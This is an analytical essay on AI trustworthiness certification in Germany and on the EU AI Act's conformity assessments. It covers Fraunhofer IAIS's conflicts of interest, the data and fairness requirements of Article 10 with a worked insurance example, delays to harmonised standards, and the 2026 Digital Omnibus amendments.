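The available surveys do not show whether companies would pay more for an assessed AI product, or even prefer one at the same price. Fink and colleagues cite figures from Bitkom, the German digital industry association, showing that more than half of companies in Germany are looking into AI but only about 17 to 20 percent use it productively. About 64 percent see themselves as latecomers, and 78 percent see AI as an opportunity. Many companies evidently find it hard to introduce AI, and a good standard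 might help them choose a product.

For *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed eight experts from manufacturing, education, consultancies and affected companies and associations. The experts disagreed about the benefits and risks of certification but largely agreed on what would make it workable: companies of every size must be able to manage it, it should demand no more than is technically necessary, and a shortage of certifiers must not delay new products. They also wanted to know how long a certificate lasts and which changes would invalidate it. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the interviews dealt more with certification under the planned AI Act than with a voluntary label.

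Kutz and colleagues also say that voluntary self-assessment and voluntary outside certification both improve quality, but that only outside certification affects the company's public image. If they are right, a company that takes the cheapest route through the MISSION KI standard may build a better product without gaining much marketing advantage.

A direct test would compare the sales, prices or tender results of similar products with and without an assessment. It would also have to account for companies with good products being more likely to seek one. Until someone runs such a test, the competitive advantage remains a reasonable hypothesis.

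### Cost, rival labels and false assurance

The standard's developers have a good answer to the worry about small firms. Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, points out in VDE's announcement that start-ups have few people and little money, and that clear guidelines show them where to improve. The analysis of protection needs also spares them work on matters that hardly affect their product. Companies can save the assessor's fee by doing without an assessor, but the result then lacks the independence that would make it convincing to a sceptical customer.

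Rival labels are a harder problem. In 2023, Kutz and colleagues listed a seal from Munich Re's CertAI that drew partly on the Fraunhofer catalog. They also listed certificates from TÜV IT and the planned certifier CertifAI, a venture of PwC and DEKRA. PwC and CertifAI both joined the MISSION KI consortium, but MISSION KI could not stop new labels elsewhere. In Austria, Know Center (2026) now awards its own "Trustworthy AI" certification and also calls trust a "key competitive factor". Some of the researchers who tried the Fraunhofer catalog on an art installation work there. Common criteria would let buyers compare these labels, and the single protected mark that Baeva and colleagues proposed would help even more.

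Customers may also take a pass as proof that a product is safe, when it means only that the documented measures looked adequate for one version and one use. Fink and colleagues warn of "greenwashing", a gap between what a company announces and what it does. The warning also applies to their own point about sales, because a company can commit publicly to trustworthy AI with almost no effort or expense. A published test report with the grades and the assessor's name would give customers firmer evidence.

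### An institute that sells what it recommends

Fraunhofer IAIS earns money from the assessments whose benefits it describes. Its flyer for the "AI Trustworthiness Check" lists Poretschkin as the contact and promises an independent evaluation by neutral experts. When the AI Act came into force, he welcomed the law in a release from Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) that also advertised a new service for companies. When his department opened in 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS said the department would help establish "new business models" for testing AI, with the testing and certification industry among its intended customers.

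None of this makes the criteria wrong. The institute's catalog is free, and anyone can use the MISSION KI software without hiring Fraunhofer or VDE. Poretschkin also put his name to a paper recommending accredited assessors and a say for consumer groups, which would limit the influence of organisations like his own.

The conflict of interest matters most for the claim about competitive advantage, because companies have to rely on that claim when deciding whether to buy an assessment. A company can check the errors an assessor finds in its software, but before paying, it will find it much harder to check whether a good report will bring in more customers.

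## The AI Act: turning legal requirements into tests

The AI Act permits the uses of AI it calls high-risk only under strict requirements. High-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet those requirements. Poretschkin discussed these assessments in June 2024, weeks before the Act came into force, in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Scaling AI Assessments* (2024), the call for papers for a symposium. He described them as an important part of the law and said that, because there are so many AI systems, assessments must become as marketable as possible, with test tools and automated procedures.

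Suppose an assessor needs 20 working days per system and a bank runs 50 systems. One round of assessments takes 1,000 working days, more than four years for one person, and the bank has to repeat part of the work whenever it changes a system. Software can rerun the calculations overnight, but it saves much less time on deciding what to calculate and which results are acceptable.

The symposium took place in Cologne on 30 September and 1 October 2024. Its fifteen published papers cover topics such as a method for assessing robustness, the accreditation of certifiers and a trial of a certification scheme. Three legal scholars discussed what the AI Act requires of generative AI and how the Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The organisers also asked how an assessor should deal with a model that a company buys and can hardly inspect.

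In the preface to the proceedings, Görge and colleagues, including Poretschkin, concede that nobody has yet established a "definitive, distinct procedure" for assuring the quality of AI. The first commercial assessments were just appearing, and assessors had little experience with different kinds of system. The preface also calls automation a prerequisite for growing the business. Several members of the programme committee worked for companies in this market, including TÜV AI.Lab and CertifAI, which may be one reason business models got so much attention.

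### A model that may or may not be AI

Poretschkin (2025) discusses the requirements themselves in *Die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, his September 2025 guest article for German actuaries, who calculate risks and prices for insurers. He points out that the Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An insurer's recruitment software may also count as high-risk. Actuaries share responsibility for applying the law because they choose the type of model and set its thresholds. They had already translated the GDPR and Solvency II, the EU's supervisory rules for insurers, into working procedures, but Poretschkin finds the uncertainty much greater with the AI Act.

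The uncertainty starts with the question of whether a model is AI at all. His example is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which an insurer might use to predict whether a customer will become unable to work:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here p is the estimated probability, the x values are facts about the customer, such as age and occupation, and the b values are weights. An actuary typically chooses the formula and the facts, and a computer finds the weights that best fit the insurer's past cases.

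The Act's definition of AI depends mainly on whether a system can infer. One can argue that the model is machine learning and falls under the Act, because the computer inferred the weights from data. One can also argue that it is a rule-based system doing simple data processing, because people had already chosen the variables and the form of the relationship. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition are not binding, and Poretschkin says their unfortunate wording failed to bring the clarity people wanted.

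This distinction doesn't matter to the customer, because an insurer can overcharge a group of people with a logistic regression just as it can with a neural network. But an insurer that decides its regression is not AI avoids the Act's duties for it. It could still run the same tests, because a tester can count a model's errors without knowing what kind of model it is.

### What Article 10 leaves open

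Article 10 of the Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Poretschkin objects that it is unclear what "representative" means here and when data are representative enough.

Suppose an insurer has records of 10,000 past customers that perfectly represent its customer base. They include 400 self-employed roofers, 12 of whom became unable to work. If the model identifies 9 of those 12 cases, its true detection rate for roofers could still be anywhere from about 45 to 90 percent. Adding roofers from other sources would make the test more precise, but the data would then no longer represent the insurer's customers. And if the insurer used to reject people with back trouble, its records contain little information about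 how such people would fare, however many roofers it adds.

Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination. Poretschkin notes that it is still open which fairness metric, or which underlying idea of fairness, would satisfy this duty. He sees similar gaps in the articles on transparency, accuracy and robustness.

The gap exists partly because EU legislators write general requirements for products and leave the technical details to standards bodies, which can update them more easily. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, objects that the Act makes technical specifications the main way of determining compliance but stays vague about them, and so leaves the decisions to the standards organisations. But a single metric for every high-risk use would have been a poor alternative, because reasonable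 metrics can contradict each other.

### Why one kind of fairness can exclude another

Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag applicants at high risk of becoming unable to work, and charges flagged applicants a higher premium. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 10 percent are at high risk in group A and 20 percent in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80 percent of the high-risk applicants and 10 percent of the rest.

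| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of the group flagged | 17% | 24% |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 67% |

Across the same 2,000 people, the model treats both groups alike when judged by its error rates. It is harder on group B when judged by how often it flags people, because members of that group pay the higher premium more often. It is harder on group A when judged by how reliable its flags are, because more than half of the people in that group who pay extra don't have the high risk.

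Better programming cannot remove the conflict. If r is the share of true cases in a group, the model flags 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) of the group, or 0.1 + 0.7r. With these error rates, the model must flag two groups at different rates if their values of r differ.

The insurer could make the flagging rates equal by dropping 70 of group B's 240 flags at random. It would then flag 17 percent of both groups, but it would catch only about 57 percent of the true cases in group B, against 80 percent in group A. It would also wrongly flag about 7 percent of the rest of group B, against 10 percent of the rest of group A. The automation Poretschkin called for in 2024 makes this conflict easy to see, because a computer can calculate these figures instantly, but the insurer still has to decide which difference it can justify.

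Poretschkin has worked on this kind of decision for credit checks. With Genovesi, Mönig and other colleagues, he proposes three minimum fairness requirements for AI that assesses creditworthiness, as a starting point for a standard. The requirements are meant to prevent unfair practices in the use of such systems as well as unfair results, so a lender could not meet them with a good score on a metric alone. In 2024 he published another paper on credit scoring, with Feldkamp, Kappler, Schmitz and Weiss, which combines legal and technical analysis to interpret Article 10's data requirements.

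### His advice to companies

For now, Poretschkin recommends that companies borrow from existing technical standards. Several ISO and IEC standards define terms such as representativeness and relevance for data. Schmitz and Poretschkin (2024) reviewed the international standards on bias and data quality in *Analyzing the baseline for harmonized standards* to see what they offer for the AI Act. Insurers already know the ISO standards for managing information security, but Poretschkin says they have less practice with technical standards than safety-regulated industries do, and should build expertise.

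This is sensible but gives a company limited legal protection. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then accepted. An ISO standard does not have this effect by itself, so an insurer that follows one carefully could still have to convince an authority that its data are good enough.

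He also points companies to guidelines from authorities and other organisations, including QUAIDAL, a set of quality criteria for training data that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published in 2025.

Where standards and guidelines are not specific enough, Poretschkin wants lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians to study concrete cases together. He argues that they need a common language because computer scientists and statisticians judge quality with metrics, while lawyers prefer verbal descriptions and often struggle with quantitative requirements. In the insurance example, the statistician could show how each metric changes the number of people who pay extra, and the lawyer could explain which differences the law might allow. This is the best of his suggestions because the two would be discussing the same 240 flags rather than fairness in general.

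His own department appears to work in this way. According to AIDAQ, Fabian Malms has two master's degrees in law and spent ten years in the financial sector. He was due to speak in September 2026 on applying the Act to high-risk systems and AI agents.

The article ends with advice to start the analysis early and involve actuaries, IT specialists, data scientists, lawyers and compliance staff. Poretschkin writes that companies that start early will be well prepared for the regulation and can strengthen trust in their AI-supported processes. When he wrote this, the high-risk duties were due to apply to insurers in less than a year, on 2 August 2026.

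### The law in late 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments by the European Parliament and Council of the EU dated 8 July, then moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for providers of the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for life and health insurance. For AI in products covered by certain EU product laws, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

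The standards were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Both bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and the extended one in August. In October 2025 they said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final formal vote on a standard if the consultation before it went well. They would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version.

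By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management framework for organisations that provide AI systems. It supports Article 17 of the Act and covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision on the standard.

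The other standards for high-risk AI were still in development. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. An older Portail Qualité sheet includes two drafts directly relevant to Poretschkin's questions about Article 10, one on dataset quality and one on managing bias.

EN 18286 is therefore a standard for assessing processes. It can help an insurer organise its work and keep good records, but the insurer still has no harmonised standard for deciding whether 12 roofers are enough or which error rates to compare. The gaps Poretschkin described in Article 10 remain open more than a year after his article.

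### Does the delay weaken his case?

In the amendments, the legislators attribute the delay partly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They also expected companies to face much higher costs under the old timetable. Poretschkin had made much the same complaint about the standards, writing that companies were already putting the law into practice while many of the documents they needed did not exist.

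The delay weakens Poretschkin's case for starting early. An insurer that ignored his advice gained sixteen months and broke no rule, while one that chose a fairness metric in 2025 may have to choose again when the standard on bias appears. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that the EU has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Poretschkin does not share that view, but both have reason to doubt that a later date will make the requirements clearer.

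The amendments also give companies a reason to launch systems early and then avoid redesigning them. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the new date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption fits poorly with Poretschkin's call for continuous testing, because an old insurance model could remain exempt even as its customers' jobs and illnesses come to differ from those in its training data.

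Some factory software will probably stay outside the high-risk rules. The amendments clarify that an AI system used only for quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. This would apply to a camera system that checks metal parts for scratches. For such products, Poretschkin has to rely on the commercial arguments for testing.

The amendments make an early start easier in one respect, though, by reducing the conflict between testing for fairness and protecting personal data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct biases, under strict safeguards. The amendments extend this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary. They also clarify that providers of high-risk systems can use the permission to prepare before their duties apply.

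An insurer would benefit from starting now on work that a later standard is unlikely to undo, such as listing its models, documenting where the data came from and measuring errors for each group. The insurer would be wise to treat any threshold it sets as provisional.

### Legal concepts that resist a number

A deeper objection to fixed limits would remain even if every standard were finished. Under discrimination law, whether people may be treated differently often depends on whether there is a good reason in the circumstances. A fixed limit, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points between two groups, would prohibit some justified differences and allow some unjustified ones.

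*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the wider mismatch: product safety law, the tradition behind harmonised standards, assumes that harm can be measured quantitatively and compared with an acceptable level of risk. The paper is about people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, which the Act aims to make human supervisors aware of. It suggests that the best check might be an experiment testing whether a particular form of supervision is prone to this bias, but says legislators and standards bodies are unlikely to want to require one for every high-risk system. The obstacle here is partly the cost of measuring, so the cheaper assessments Poretschkin calls for would help.

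Fairness is harder to turn into a test. *Fairness, Erklärbarkeit und Transparenz bei KI-Anwendungen im Sicherheitsbereich*, an article on AI in the security field, argues against treating fairness purely as a statistical exercise. It says the fairness of an AI system depends on whether those responsible explain their choice of method so that others can understand it and hold them to account for it.

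A numerical target can make a system worse. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* notes that, under the Act, a system that fulfils a specification counts as compliant, regardless of how else the adaptation changed it. If a standard required equal flagging rates, the insurer could meet it by deleting 70 flags at random, as in the example above. The model would then pass but miss 43 percent of the true cases in group B.

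Poretschkin concedes much of this when he writes that lawyers often struggle with quantitative requirements. He proposes working through examples until the people involved agree on what a legal term means for one particular use, and he does not ask for a threshold that fits every system. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testing fairness requires such a threshold, and the credit papers show that he has tried to take this approach himself.

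It leaves open who may decide when experts disagree. For standards, a committee of CEN and CENELEC decides and the Commission reviews its work. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive that process is. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the law currently gives outside assessment bodies a role only for biometric systems, so an insurer will choose its own fairness metric and judge its own result. If it records which metrics it rejected and why, a supervisory authority or a court can at least examine the choice later, when a customer from group A questions a high premium.
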